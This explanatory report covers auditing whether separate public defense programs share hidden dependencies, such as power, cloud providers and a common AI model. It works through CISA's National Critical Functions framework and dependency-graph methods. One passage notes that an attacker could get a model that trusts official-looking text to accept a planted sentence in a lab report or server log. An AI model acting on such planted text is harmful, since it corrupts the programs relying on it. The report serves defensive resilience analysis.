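# Mapping the dependencies of national critical functions to check whether defense programs can fail together

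## What a diversity audit looks for

A diversity audit checks whether one cause could disable several defense programs at about the same time. A defense program is an organized public effort, not necessarily military, to prevent, detect or respond to one kind of threat, such as a disease outbreak, a cyberattack or a forged emergency message. Governments usually set up a separate program for each kind of threat. The auditor examines the electricity, software, rented cloud computers and AI models that these programs need, and looks for any item that more than one program depends on. The ideas for such audits come mostly from nuclear safety engineering and the study of infrastructure.

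Two programs are independent, in the statistical sense, if learning that one has failed gives no reason to think the other more likely to have failed. Programs with separate budgets, managers and contracts may still not be independent. Nuclear plants have spare safety systems to provide this independence, but Mitchell observed in *A Cause-Defense Approach to the Understanding and Analysis of Common Cause Failures* that single events often undo the very high reliability that spare systems should provide in theory. Public programs that move onto rented computing face a similar risk. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls this "compounded dependence". A huge range of organizations come to rely on a few shared systems, some of them obscure subsystems inside the cloud, and the failure of one could set off a chain of collapses.

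### Dependency, redundancy and diversity

A dependency exists when one thing needs another to work. The *Infrastructure Dependency Primer*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a water plant that relies on outside producers for its chemicals and electricity. A shared dependency is something that two or more defense programs need, whether or not the people who run them know it. Gas, electric and water lines often follow the same strip of land, and CISA points out that a single disruption can hit all of them. An excavator, for example, can cut off all three services to a household, even though the household buys them separately.

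Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. A traveler who sets two alarm clocks for an early flight has redundancy, but if both clocks plug into the wall, a power cut in the night stops them both. Diversity means using different ways to do the job, so that a single cause does not defeat them all. The traveler would have diversity if one of the clocks were a wind-up.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary requires diverse components to have different attributes "so as to reduce the possibility of common cause failure". Electropedia's *diversity* (2014), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, gives a looser definition that covers any two different ways of reaching an objective. The IAEA's definition is more useful for an audit because it excludes differences that give no protection. For example, having two brands of clock doesn't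 help during a power cut if both are plugged into the same socket. Differences in agency, contractor or product name may likewise give no protection.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several things fail at about the same time. *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions* (Prier, Strong and Welburn, 2023), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives the example of houses on a floodplain, which flood together because of where they stand. It contrasts this with a coincidence in which two cars hit two transformers on opposite sides of a city at the same time, and the whole city goes dark although nothing connects the crashes.

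A cascade is a failure that spreads step by step from one system to others that depend on it. For instance, a power cut stops the telephone network, and the water company then loses contact with its pumps. Cascades and common-cause failures often occur together. If a cloud provider's outage stops two programs, the failure has cascaded from the provider to each program, and the programs have also suffered a common-cause failure.

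Failures can happen "at about the same time" without being simultaneous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains that failures from a shared cause tend to come close together, and that they count if they fall within or near the period for which the equipment has to work, often 24 hours in a reactor study. For a defense program, the natural equivalent is the length of the emergency. An outbreak can last for months, which stretches the idea considerably, but a faulty software update that disables one program in the first week and another in the fourth would still leave the government without both.

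### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that each of three programs is out of action 5% of the time. (These figures are for illustration and are not estimates for any real program.) If the programs are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, which comes to a little over an hour a year.

Now suppose that 1 of those 5 percentage points comes from a single cause that takes down all three programs together. Each program still fails 5% of the time, so a manager who looks only at her own program sees no change. But all three are now down whenever the shared cause strikes, and also on the rare occasions when their separate troubles coincide:

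0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.0101.

Here 0.0404 is the chance that a program fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent, which keeps its total chance of failure at 5%. The three programs now fail together about 1% of the time, or between three and four days a year, which is about 80 times as often as before.

Almost all of that 1% comes from the shared cause, so the usual improvements do little to reduce it. A fourth program with the same exposure would leave the figure where it is, whereas an independent one would cut it to a twentieth. Even a shared cause that contributed only a tenth of a percentage point would make the three programs fail together about nine times as often as independence would predict.

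A fair objection to caring about this number is that the three defense programs guard against different things. A reactor's spare pumps all do the same job, so losing every one of them may mean an accident. But a wastewater laboratory could not have caught a forged message even if it had been working, and the total hours of lost protection are the same whether the programs fail together or separately. The objection has some merit for unrelated natural hazards, and an auditor might reasonably give joint failure a low priority in that case.

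This argument is much weaker against an attacker, who can wait until all three programs are down or cause them to fail together. Sometimes the cause of the failure is itself one of the threats. For example, a cyberattack on a shared supplier can disable the program that is supposed to detect cyberattacks, along with the others.

### A hypothetical example

Consider three hypothetical programs in one country. Program A analyzes wastewater for pathogens, Program B detects intrusions into the computer networks of utilities, and Program C detects forged emergency messages. Three different agencies run them, three different contractors built them, and the products have different names. On an organization chart they are three boxes with no line between them. The facts underneath are these:

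| Hypothetical program | Cloud services | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A: wastewater analysis | Runs on cloud X | Calls model M |
| B: intrusion detection | Runs on cloud Y; staff log in through X's identity service | Calls M through a reseller |
| C: forged-message detection | Runs on cloud X | Open-weight model trained on M's outputs |

An identity service checks who a user is and decides whether to let them in. B's agency chose cloud Y and may well think it is a customer of Y alone, since the link to X is in the log-in settings. The reseller includes M in its own product, so B's contract may not mention M.

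C is the hardest case. Its contractor runs a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can do because the developer has published the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The contractor has no dealings with M's developer. But the open-weight model's developer trained it on M's answers, and it may have picked up some of M's mistakes along with M's skills.

In this hypothetical example, each agency made a sensible purchase and could truthfully describe its own supplier. An auditor would find the overlap only by examining all three programs together and tracing their dependencies at least one step beyond the direct suppliers.

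### Three ways a shared supplier can hurt

**The supplier becomes unavailable.** Sometimes the cause is technical. In one failure DFRLab describes, congestion on Google's network slowed services such as YouTube and Snapchat for a long time, and also slowed the tools engineers needed to fix the problem.

The reason can also be political. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, after a dispute over military uses. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration told FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, that they had stopped or planned to. The State Department switched its chatbot to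 an OpenAI model, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, and the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also dropped Anthropic. A federal court paused the order on March 26, and the government's purchasing agency, GSA (2026), announced it was restoring access.

Nothing had broken, and these bodies have little in common apart from the supplier. The uses at stake included coding help and office automation, so the episode is evidence of how far one decision can reach, but it doesn't show that a defense program failed. In the hypothetical example, a similar order against M would stop A and B if they had no substitute ready. C would continue because it has its own copy of a different model. A complete outage of X would stop A and C. B's computers on cloud Y would keep running, but staff who had not already logged in would be locked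 out.

**Someone compromises the supplier.** The difficulty here is that the programs keep running. Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015), infrastructure analysts at Argonne National Laboratory, distinguish several ways a data flow can go wrong. An attacker can intercept the data and read what should be secret, modify it on the way, or fabricate it, so that the receiver gets data the genuine sender never sent.

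In the hypothetical example, an intruder who could issue false log-ins at X's identity service might be able to read B's notes on weak points at utilities and, if A and C also use that service, alter A's pathogen readings and feed C a false record of which messages are genuine. The staff might notice none of it. The IAEA warns that a fault in a backup system may stay hidden until someone needs the system. Detection programs have the same weakness, because staff see no alert whether an alarm is disabled or there is nothing to detect.

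**The supplier gives the same wrong answer everywhere.** A product can work as its developer built it and still be wrong, without any outage or attacker. The effect can be large for copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents running the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Buying different models does not fully solve the problem because of error correlation, which means that two systems go wrong on the same cases more often than their separate error rates predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

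Forecasts and exam questions differ from pathogen data, and the three hypothetical programs also work on different material from one another. If M fails to recognize one virus, B is unaffected. A mistake that hurts all three would have to be more general. If M tends to treat any text presented as official as reliable, for example, an attacker could get it to accept a planted sentence in a laboratory report or a server log. The same might work on C's model with an emergency message, but only a test can show whether that model inherited the tendency.

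The precautions also differ. A standby contract with another cloud provider helps in an outage, but it does not help against false log-ins if the standby accepts them too, or against a model that makes the same mistake wherever it runs.

### The steps of the audit

The auditor can start from the US list of 55 national critical functions, the activities of government and industry whose disruption would do serious harm, because it gives agencies common names for what they rely on. The auditor maps the dependencies between these functions, then uses fault trees to find the smallest sets of failures on the map that would stop every defense program. Qualitative screening adds causes that the map leaves out, such as one maintenance procedure used at several sites. The auditor then checks whether products with different names share cloud services or AI models, and tests whether different models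 fail on the same cases. Agencies and suppliers hold much of this information, so the auditor also needs a way to get it from them. Finally, the auditor confirms each suspected shared dependency before anyone pays to remove it.

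## How the National Critical Functions describe US infrastructure

CISA published its list of 55 national critical functions in April 2019, after working with companies and officials from all 16 sectors into which the US government divides critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and health care. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines them as functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. A function can therefore fail while it is still running, as can a program with a compromised or mistaken AI model.

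### From lists of assets to functions

Before 2019, federal planners relied heavily on lists of facilities. Since 2006 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has kept a ranked list of assets whose loss would be a national or regional catastrophe. It had 1,404 entries by May 2021. An asset reaches the top level only if its loss would pass a threshold for at least two of four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials about the list for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), only four said they used it.

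Two of their complaints concern shared dependencies. Water officials found the list of little help before a major hurricane in 2017 because it could include a hospital but leave out the water system, without which the hospital would have to evacuate. The list also considered simple events that hit one asset or cluster. CISA officials gave the example of large transformers. Losing one might not meet any threshold, since the grid can usually cope, but an attacker who exploited the same flaw in many at once could do regional or national damage. A planner who ranks assets by the harm from losing each one alone will miss this kind of common-cause failure.

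The functions were CISA's attempt to describe infrastructure by what it does, and they fall into four groups. Nine functions *connect* people and systems, for example by providing internet access or satellite navigation. Another nine *distribute* things such as electricity and cargo. In the largest group, with 24 functions, officials and companies *manage* things such as wastewater, hazardous materials and national emergencies. The other 13 *supply* goods and services such as water, housing and farm products.

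*A Risk Assessment and Reduction Approach for National Critical Infrastructure* (Reinhardt, Secor and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified breakdown of the "Supply Water" function into finding, storing, treating and distributing fresh water. Each of these needs smaller functions, such as pumping and testing for contaminants. At the lowest level are the reservoirs, pumping stations and treatment plants that carry out these functions.

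Reinhardt and colleagues count 91 smaller functions and more than 70,000 physical assets within "Transport Materials by Pipeline." The smaller functions all branch from moving either liquids or gases.

The function "Provide Medical Care" shows why CISA did not rely on the 16 sectors alone. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, cited by GAO, counted ten sectors besides health care that contribute to medical care, including chemicals, energy, information technology and water. A government that plans sector by sector has nobody responsible for considering these contributions together.

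### The first decompositions

Decomposition means breaking a function into the smaller functions it needs. Kolasky (2021), who then ran the National Risk Management Center, the part of CISA responsible for this work, reported in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* that CISA had broken the 55 functions into 294 primary sub-functions, and those into 1,059 secondary ones. In many cases the analysts went further, bringing the total to 3,319. Reinhardt and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, more than 3,500, for the data that CISA and its researchers developed in fiscal year 2021.

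The analysts soon found that these decompositions did not fit together well. According to *Implementation of a Holistic Risk Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Secor, Koolman and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by CISA and the national laboratories, several research teams worked from 2019 to mid-2022 with very little common guidance. The teams consulted different experts and worked at different levels of detail. Some listed functions, while others ended up listing types of equipment.

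A team might, for example, divide the water supply into drinking water and other water, or into drinking, irrigation and grey water. Both divisions are reasonable, but each lists pumping several times, even though the job is the same. Such a list also goes out of date quickly, because a new type of system can require the team to redraw the network. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories decomposed eight of the "connect" functions, and Weinstock likewise concluded in *Generation and Application of NCF Data Network Layers for Risk Analysis* that teams needed a consistent structure to define the links between functions.

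Consistent names matter especially to an auditor, who looks for shared dependencies largely by matching entries. If one team writes "pump water" and another writes "operate pumping station", a computer search may miss that their functions share this dependency.

### The later method, step by step

The revised method begins with a fixed structure. Secor and colleagues adapted it from a theory of design that describes any designed thing by what it is for, what it does and what it consists of. Their version has four levels, which they illustrate with farming:

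| Level | What it contains | Agricultural example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One of the 55 | Produce and Provide Agricultural Products and Services |
| Action | A main activity that the function requires | Perform Agricultural Production |
| Behavior | Operate, maintain, support or connect | Operate Production |
| Operation | A specific job that a system carries out | Distribute Water for Raw Product |

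At the bottom of the example, distributing water to crops is part of operating production. Operating production is in turn part of agricultural production, which the national function needs. "Operate" is the main behavior in each action, and the other three behaviors sustain it. Every function also has two standard actions, one for management and one for regulations, standards, licensing and agreements.

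Next, the teams limited the verbs in sub-function names to a set list with a definition for each, so that "distribute" would mean the same thing on a farm as at a water company. They used language-processing software to help check the names against the rules.

The operations describe jobs in general terms, so the analysts connected them to actual places through the Infrastructure Data Taxonomy, a catalogue of facility types that the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2011. They had to link every operation to at least one type of facility, at the most detailed level available, and only to types that directly carry it out. The taxonomy links to a database at Idaho National Laboratory of more than two million facilities, so an analyst can start with "Distribute Water for Raw Product", find the types of facility that do it, and then locate particular sites on a map.

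The last step was to record dependencies. Within a function, each level depends on the one below, and operations can also depend on one another. To link different functions, the teams listed the resources each function provides and requires, such as electricity, transportation and communications, and matched the two lists. This produced too many links, many of them indirect or slow to take effect, so the teams kept only direct, high-impact dependencies that would take effect within a week. These links join whole functions. As of 2024, linking individual operations across functions was still future work.

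CISA's analysts can look at the resulting data in three ways. The function view shows services and how they relate. The asset view shows facilities, their locations and what they need from one another. The entity view shows who owns, operates or regulates the facilities.

### The software and its first tests

The Suite of Tools for the Analysis of Risk (STAR) is a web application that combines these views. Secor and colleagues list eight questions that an analyst can answer with it, using water as the example. The analyst first finds the water facilities in an area, the other infrastructure connected to them, and the effects if one is compromised. She then finds the shortest path by which a failure could travel between two facilities, and uses measures of network position (explained in the next section) to identify the most important facility. Finally, she can see which national functions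 that facility supports, how the effects of its loss would spread among them, and which reports she can export.

In one example, a wastewater plant sends treated water through pumping stations to a power station, which supplies electricity through several substations. The asset view is enough to trace that path. The function view also shows which national services a failure would affect, and analysts can use it for a city, a region or the whole country.

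Analysts first tried an earlier version of the software on an imagined cyberattack against the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast. They chose the scenario before criminals attacked the company in May 2021. Reinhardt and colleagues report that 18 functions depended directly on "Transport Materials by Pipeline", and that all 55 depended on it within three links. One of the less obvious was "Manage Wastewater", which depended on the pipeline function through "Store Fuel and Maintain Reserves".

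If every function is within three links of pipelines, knowing that a link exists does little to help an official decide what to protect. The official also needs to know how strong the link is and how soon it matters, which is presumably why the later method filters for both.

Another trial came closer to the problem of a shared AI model, because many users relied on one technology and the danger was wrong data as well as an outage. Griffith (2023), in *Systems Analysis at Sandia National Labs*, describes an imagined attacker who tries to corrupt farm data by compromising the wireless networks that farms use to manage equipment. Analysts used the decompositions to find the affected parts of the agriculture and food functions. They found possible effects from growing through to distribution, though these varied greatly with the type of farming, and Sandia labels the results notional. The analysts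 knew from the scenario which technology to examine, but an auditor looking for a hidden shared dependency would not have that information.

### How well the framework suits a diversity audit

CISA mainly uses the framework to work out what else a failure will affect, whereas an auditor starts from defense programs and works back to the dependencies they share. Several choices in the framework that suit CISA's purpose make the auditor's task harder.

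The operations describe what has to be done but not how anyone does it. Secor and colleagues chose this rule deliberately. It keeps the map valid when technology changes, and it lets analysts work without the details of real systems, which companies may not share. The same map might also work for another country. But an AI model is part of how a job gets done, so the map leaves it out. If a laboratory's staff stop interpreting test results themselves and send them to a model instead, the job keeps the same name and the same place on the map. In the hypothetical example, the function map would look the same before and after the three programs came to rely on model M.

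The one-week filter is also sensible. Without it, remote connections would fill the map, and CISA's analysts sometimes have very little time. Griffith mentions that they had a week to answer a request about electromagnetic pulses. However, an AI model is often an indirect dependency, as M is for Program B, and harm from a model can be slow to appear. If M began to miss a pathogen, the wastewater plants would keep treating sewage, Program A would keep issuing reports, and doctors might notice the outbreak only weeks later. An analyst who applied the filter correctly would therefore leave out the dependency on M.

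As of 2024, the entity view held little more than the owners and operators of facilities, and a fuller network of organizations was still a plan. A common supplier, such as a cloud provider or a model developer, would usually be missing because it neither owns nor operates the facilities it serves. Supplier registers, which a later section covers, are a better source for finding common suppliers.

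The facility catalogue's age adds to the problem. It dates from 2011, when nobody was selling access to large language models, so it is unlikely to have a suitable category for them. Secor and colleagues expect to revisit the links once CISA finishes a new version of the catalogue.

CISA has considered shared technology. Kolasky lists "dependence on a common technology" and "provision by few entities" among weaknesses that could cause national harm. He suggests asking how widespread such a dependence is, such as whether many natural gas compressor stations use pumps from one manufacturer, and notes that certain operating systems help deliver most of the functions. He also distinguishes how widespread a weakness is from how many people one incident affects, so poor security at water plants across the country is a national weakness even if each break-in affects only one town.

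Reinhardt and colleagues describe a way to record a shared item. Their simplified water function lists pumping stations under both treatment and distribution. If both entries refer to the same station, an analyst can add a link between them. An auditor could do the same with M wherever it appears under a different product name. The framework can therefore record the information an audit needs, but someone has to collect it first.

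### The three hypothetical programs on the map

Suppose that the country in the hypothetical example adopts the US list. None of its three programs is a national critical function in itself, but each one supports or relies on several:

| Hypothetical program | Closest functions | What the function map leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A: wastewater analysis | Manage Wastewater; Provide Medical Care | Cloud X; model M |
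| B: intrusion detection | Supply Water; Distribute Electricity | Log-in through X; M behind the reseller |
| C: forged-message detection | Prepare for and Manage Emergencies; Provide Public Safety | Cloud X; a model trained on M's outputs |

The exercise is useful for finding physical dependencies. All three programs need electricity and communications, so a long blackout could stop them together even if they shared no computer systems. Program A also needs samples from a working wastewater system, which in the Colonial test depended on fuel reserves and pipelines. The people who run A may think of it as a laboratory program and may never have considered that it depends on fuel.

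The map is much less helpful for digital dependencies. The 55 functions include one for providing information technology products and services and another for identity management. An auditor could record that all three programs rely on both, but so do most modern government programs. The technology function covers cloud X, cloud Y, the reseller and M's developer, so the three programs would have the same entries even if they shared no suppliers.

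The auditor can get around this by recording the product that performs each job, its supplier, and the supplier's own suppliers. Program A's entry for analyzing samples would then lead to M directly, and B's entry for detecting intrusions would lead to M through the reseller, even though the two jobs have different names and belong to different functions. Program C would still look separate, because its contractor buys nothing from M's developer. To connect C with M, the auditor has to find out how the developer of C's model trained it.

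### How CISA has used it, and what others made of it

CISA used the functions most visibly during the COVID-19 pandemic. It drew up a register of risks to each function from shortages of goods, absent workers, sudden changes in demand and a worsening cyber threat. According to GAO, the framework also informed CISA's guidance on which workers were essential and its technical support for vaccine manufacturers.

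When ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, CISA published an assessment of the likely effects by function. It expected fuel to back up in storage on the Gulf Coast, forcing refineries there to slow down or stop. The East Coast would use up its reserves, and there would be too few fuel trucks to make up the difference, partly because qualified drivers were already scarce. CISA expected a prolonged shutdown to harm many functions.

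Both examples are evidence that the functions help officials think through the consequences of a known emergency. They are weaker evidence that the functions would help with an audit, because CISA was not trying in either case to find an unknown dependency shared by separate programs.

GAO found that the framework was not well understood outside CISA's headquarters. Of the 25 federal and other officials and industry representatives it interviewed, seven knew of CISA's new direction and supported it. Most said they were not involved, did not know about the framework, or were unclear about its goals. They did not know how the framework related to setting priorities, how it affected their plans, or where their organizations fit in. Officials from one state said CISA's presentations were too complicated to use. Five of the six cybersecurity advisers in CISA's regional offices were not using the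 functions or did not understand how they would affect the organizations they advised. Advisers in one region complained that the list made all 55 functions equally critical, so it gave them no priorities.

CISA replied that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know the framework, because it was meant for national and cross-sector risks, but accepted that it needed to connect the functions better with local work. This is a reasonable defense, and GAO's interviews may not be representative because they covered only four sectors and six states. The lack of local familiarity is still a practical problem for an audit, because a utility engineer or laboratory manager is often the person who knows which software a job relies on. An auditor should probably ask these people about their systems in their own terms and assign the answers to functions afterward.

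GAO later accepted that CISA had done enough to involve others, after CISA set up a federal working group and created profiles of the organizations that support each function. GAO had also recommended that CISA write down the framework's goals and how it would reach them. That recommendation was still open in GAO's June 2024 update, five years after CISA published the list.

### The framework in late 2026

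It is unclear how much CISA will use the functions from now on. Reducing cyber risk to them was a central aim of CISA's *Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2025, and in November 2025 the agency's website still described the framework as ongoing work. Since then, the budget and the strategy have moved away from the functions.

*Budget 2027*, President Trump's formal request to Congress for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, proposes cutting CISA's funding by $707 million. After transfers and other adjustments, the net reduction would be a little over $385 million, leaving CISA with $2.49 billion, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals. The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, through which CISA developed the functional framework, would lose $18.5 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this is most of the center's budget, and that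 another group that analyzes strategic risks would lose more than half of its $64 million. Congress has often approved smaller cuts than the president proposed, according to eSecurity Planet's *2027 POTUS Budget Proposal Targets CISA With Funding Cuts*.

The same request includes $5 million for a National Risk Register, which Trump had required by executive order. The register is supposed to identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, and CISA is to help the White House develop it. CISA had earlier planned its own register, organized around the 55 functions. The existing decompositions could feed into the national register if it is also organized by function, but much of that work may go unused if the register lists risks by sector or threat.

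On October 26, 2026, CISA released a new strategy, *CISA 2030*, which it says advances the administration's National Resilience Strategy of June 2026. CISA intends to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. This change fits poorly with STAR, because Secor and colleagues presented its ability to cover all hazards and all threats as one of its strengths. Neither MeriTalk's account of the strategy nor Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) mentions the 55 functions.

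A greater focus on consequences could still help an auditor, because the failure of a cloud provider that supports many defense programs would do great harm. The strategy also promises more transparency about software supply chains. But the old list of assets ranked infrastructure by consequences too, and it left out the transformers because losing any one of them would not have been serious enough. CISA could repeat that mistake with AI models if it judges the loss of each program separately. The failure of Program A, B or C alone might rank low, even though the failure of M could disable A and B together.

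CISA has limited staff for this work. In June 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised "ruthless prioritization" while the agency made nearly 200 job offers to rebuild its depleted workforce, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). The October strategy gives CISA 60 days to begin reviewing its services and 180 days, until late April 2027, to produce an implementation plan. The strategy does not identify which services will get fewer resources, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

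## Tracing dependencies between functions

To trace dependencies, an analyst turns the list of functions into a directed graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is something that can fail, such as a function, facility or supplier. An arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first, so a failure would spread in the direction of the arrow. Everything you can reach by following the arrows backward from a program is *upstream* of it. In the hypothetical example, an arrow runs from cloud X to Program A, so X is upstream of A.

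### What each arrow should record

*A Functional All-Hazard Approach to Critical Infrastructure Dependency Analysis* (Hruska, McGillivary and Edsall, 2022) describes All-Hazards Analysis, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory that attaches a good deal of information to each arrow. Analysts first write a profile for each type of facility, listing what it requires and provides. For example, a pump station on a fuel pipeline requires refined fuel, electricity and network connectivity, and provides refined fuel to the next stretch of pipe. Each individual station inherits the profile of its type. The software allows an arrow only from a facility that provides something to one that requires it.

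The table lists the main things an analyst records, with made-up values for one arrow in the hypothetical example.

| Information | How All-Hazards Analysis records it | Hypothetical arrow from X's identity service to Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The commodity, service or data that flows | Log-in checks |
| Strength | From 1 (little or no effect) to 4 (facility inoperative) | 3: the computers run, but new log-ins fail |
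| Share | Percentage of the need that this source can meet | 100% |
| Time until the loss matters | Minutes that a stored supply lasts | 480: staff stay logged in for eight hours |
| Substitute | Another source, and the time needed to switch | Emergency accounts, after 720 minutes |
| Confidence | From 1 (outdated or a rule of thumb) to 4 (the operator recently confirmed it) | 2: an old published manual |

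With these values, B's staff could keep working for eight hours after the identity service failed, but would then have no access for four hours, until the emergency accounts were ready. If the agency could prepare the accounts in six hours instead of twelve, B's staff would not lose access. A plain arrow from X to B would not show this difference.

The software also sorts possible suppliers by distance. Distance is a sensible way to guess which substation serves a pump station, but it doesn't help identify which log-in service a system uses, since that service could be on another continent.

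Much of the information comes from people who run facilities. Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities in the United States* (2016) draws on 3,174 facility surveys that a Department of Homeland Security program conducted from January 2011 to September 2014. Analysts can combine such surveys with a view of how whole systems connect, as Argonne recommends in its *Regional Resiliency Assessment Program Dependency Analysis Framework*. For the three hypothetical programs, the knowledge is more scattered. B's system administrators know the log-in settings, the reseller knows whose model it sells, and possibly only the developer of C's model knows what went into its training. A later section covers how to get these facts from them.

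### Four classes of dependency

The usual way to classify the arrows comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*. They use "dependency" for a one-way link and "interdependency" for a link that runs both ways, a distinction that Petit and Lewis (2015) repeat in their briefing on the subject. Penn State World Campus reproduces the definitions of the four classes in a course on health care infrastructure:

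- **Physical:** one system needs material that another produces. A railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity.
- **Cyber:** a system needs information that reaches it through computer and communications networks. Power grids and railways both rely on computerized control systems.
- **Geographic:** one local event can affect several systems because they are close together. A power line and a fiber-optic cable may hang under the same bridge.
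- **Logical:** the link works by some other mechanism, often human decisions. When gasoline is cheap, more people drive on vacation and the highways become congested.

In the bridge example, the electricity and the data have no effect on each other, so an analyst who draws only the flows between systems won't draw an arrow between them. Making the bridge a node, with arrows to the power line and the cable, shows that both depend on it. A building that houses equipment for two programs should be a node for the same reason.

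Prier and colleagues reduce the four classes to three for the national critical functions. Their "functional" class combines physical and cyber links, their "colocated" class replaces the geographic one, and their "policy" class covers the effects of government rules, information and budgets. President Trump's order against Anthropic fits naturally in the policy class.

Cloud services and rented AI models fit the cyber class, but the link between M and Program C does not. Rinaldi and colleagues call a link cyber if one system's present state depends on information from another. C's model now runs without M, although it may have inherited some of M's mistakes. An auditor could call this a logical dependency, since that class covers everything outside the other classes. A separate label such as "trained on" would be more useful, because it would keep readers from assuming that an outage at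 M would stop C.

### Comparing what lies upstream

The most direct way to look for shared dependencies is upstream intersection. The auditor lists everything each program needs, then everything those things need, and so on for a set number of steps. Any item on more than one program's list is a possible shared dependency. She should compare the programs in pairs as well as all together, since losing two out of three may be serious enough.

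Tracing only direct dependencies can miss the largest ones. *Managing Critical Infrastructure Interdependence through Economic Input-Output Methods* analyzed the US economy and found that the largest dependencies between infrastructure systems often lie two or three steps up the supply chain. The indirect dependencies between transportation and power generation were up to ten times as large as the direct ones.

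Suppose the auditor first runs the comparison on the hypothetical example using only what the agencies know. A's agency reports cloud X and model M. B's agency reports cloud Y and the reseller's product, and C's agency reports cloud X and an open-weight model. All three agencies also report electricity and communications.

For the second run, the auditor adds three hidden facts. B's staff log in through X's identity service, the reseller's product calls M, and the developer of C's model trained it on M's outputs.

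| Hypothetical programs compared | Shared items the agencies know about | Further items after adding the hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Electricity, communications | X, M |
| A and C | Electricity, communications, X | M (through training) |
| B and C | Electricity, communications | X, M (through training) |
| All three | Electricity, communications | X, M (through training for C) |

The first run is useful because it shows that A and C both need X, which neither agency would learn from its own records. But B appears to share only basic utilities with the others, which would mean that at least one program would survive any trouble at a technology supplier. Adding three arrows to the map is enough to overturn that conclusion.

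The second result still needs interpretation, because an item on all three lists may affect the programs differently. For instance, C can run without M, but A and B cannot. The lists also don't show whether a program must have an item or can replace it. Fault trees, the subject of the next section, show this with AND and OR logic.

The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the nodes. If she draws X as a single node, all three programs lead back to it. If she draws X's computing and X's identity service separately, A's list might contain only the computing and B's only the identity service, and the match would disappear. It is safer to draw both nodes and add X as a third, with arrows to each.

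Tracing dependencies too far puts almost every function on every program's list. Prier and colleagues combine the functions they could analyze into 33 groups, and their table has a link above zero between nearly every pair. An auditor can shorten the lists by considering separately the utilities that all modern programs need.

### When an arrow is missing

In the first run, the auditor found no technology supplier that A and B shared. She would have got the same result whether she had checked B's log-in system and found it separate or had never asked about it. A map has no arrow in either case, so missing information looks the same as independence.

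*System and Sector Interdependencies*, a chapter in a homeland security handbook, cites an old warning from the commission behind the report *Critical Foundations*. The commission concluded that technical complexity could hide interdependencies until a major failure occurs.

The confidence scores in All-Hazards Analysis only partly solve this problem, because an analyst can give a low score to an arrow she doubts but not to one that nobody has drawn. For a small set of programs, the auditor could instead fill in a table with a row for each program and a column for each common kind of dependency, such as log-in, hosting, AI model and training data. Each cell would contain a supplier, "none" or "unknown". In the first run, the cells for B's log-in service and C's training data would have been "unknown", which would have shown that the result was provisional.

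### Ranking nodes by centrality

Centrality measures rank nodes by their position in the network, which can help an analyst decide which to examine first on a map with thousands of nodes. The simplest, *degree*, counts the arrows at a node. *Betweenness* counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, so failures are likely to pass through nodes that score high on it. *Eigenvector centrality* gives a node a higher score if its neighbors are well connected.

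These rankings are good for finding heavily used infrastructure, but a central node is not necessarily a common cause of failure. Electricity would rank near the top of almost any map, but a short blackout would not stop any of the three hypothetical programs if they all had generators and enough fuel. M might rank close to the bottom in a graph of a whole country because it has only two or three arrows, even though those arrows lead to the programs the auditor cares about.

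Betweenness can be especially misleading about suppliers at the edge of the map. Suppose the auditor has recorded nothing upstream of M. The reseller scores above zero because the path from M to Program B passes through it. M scores zero because no path between two other nodes passes through it. Replacing the reseller with another that also sells M would leave Program B dependent on M.

For an audit, it is better to count only the defense programs that each node can reach. In the second run, X and M would each score three out of three. This count leaves out timing and substitutes, but it measures how many programs could fail together if a node failed.

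### Estimating how far a failure spreads

The third way to analyze the graph is to estimate how much each function would lose. Economists have long used input-output tables, which record what each part of the economy buys from every other part. The inoperability input-output model adapts these tables to disruptions. Prier and colleagues cite Santos and Haimes, who used it in 2004 to study terrorism. Its equation is

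q = A\*q + c\*.

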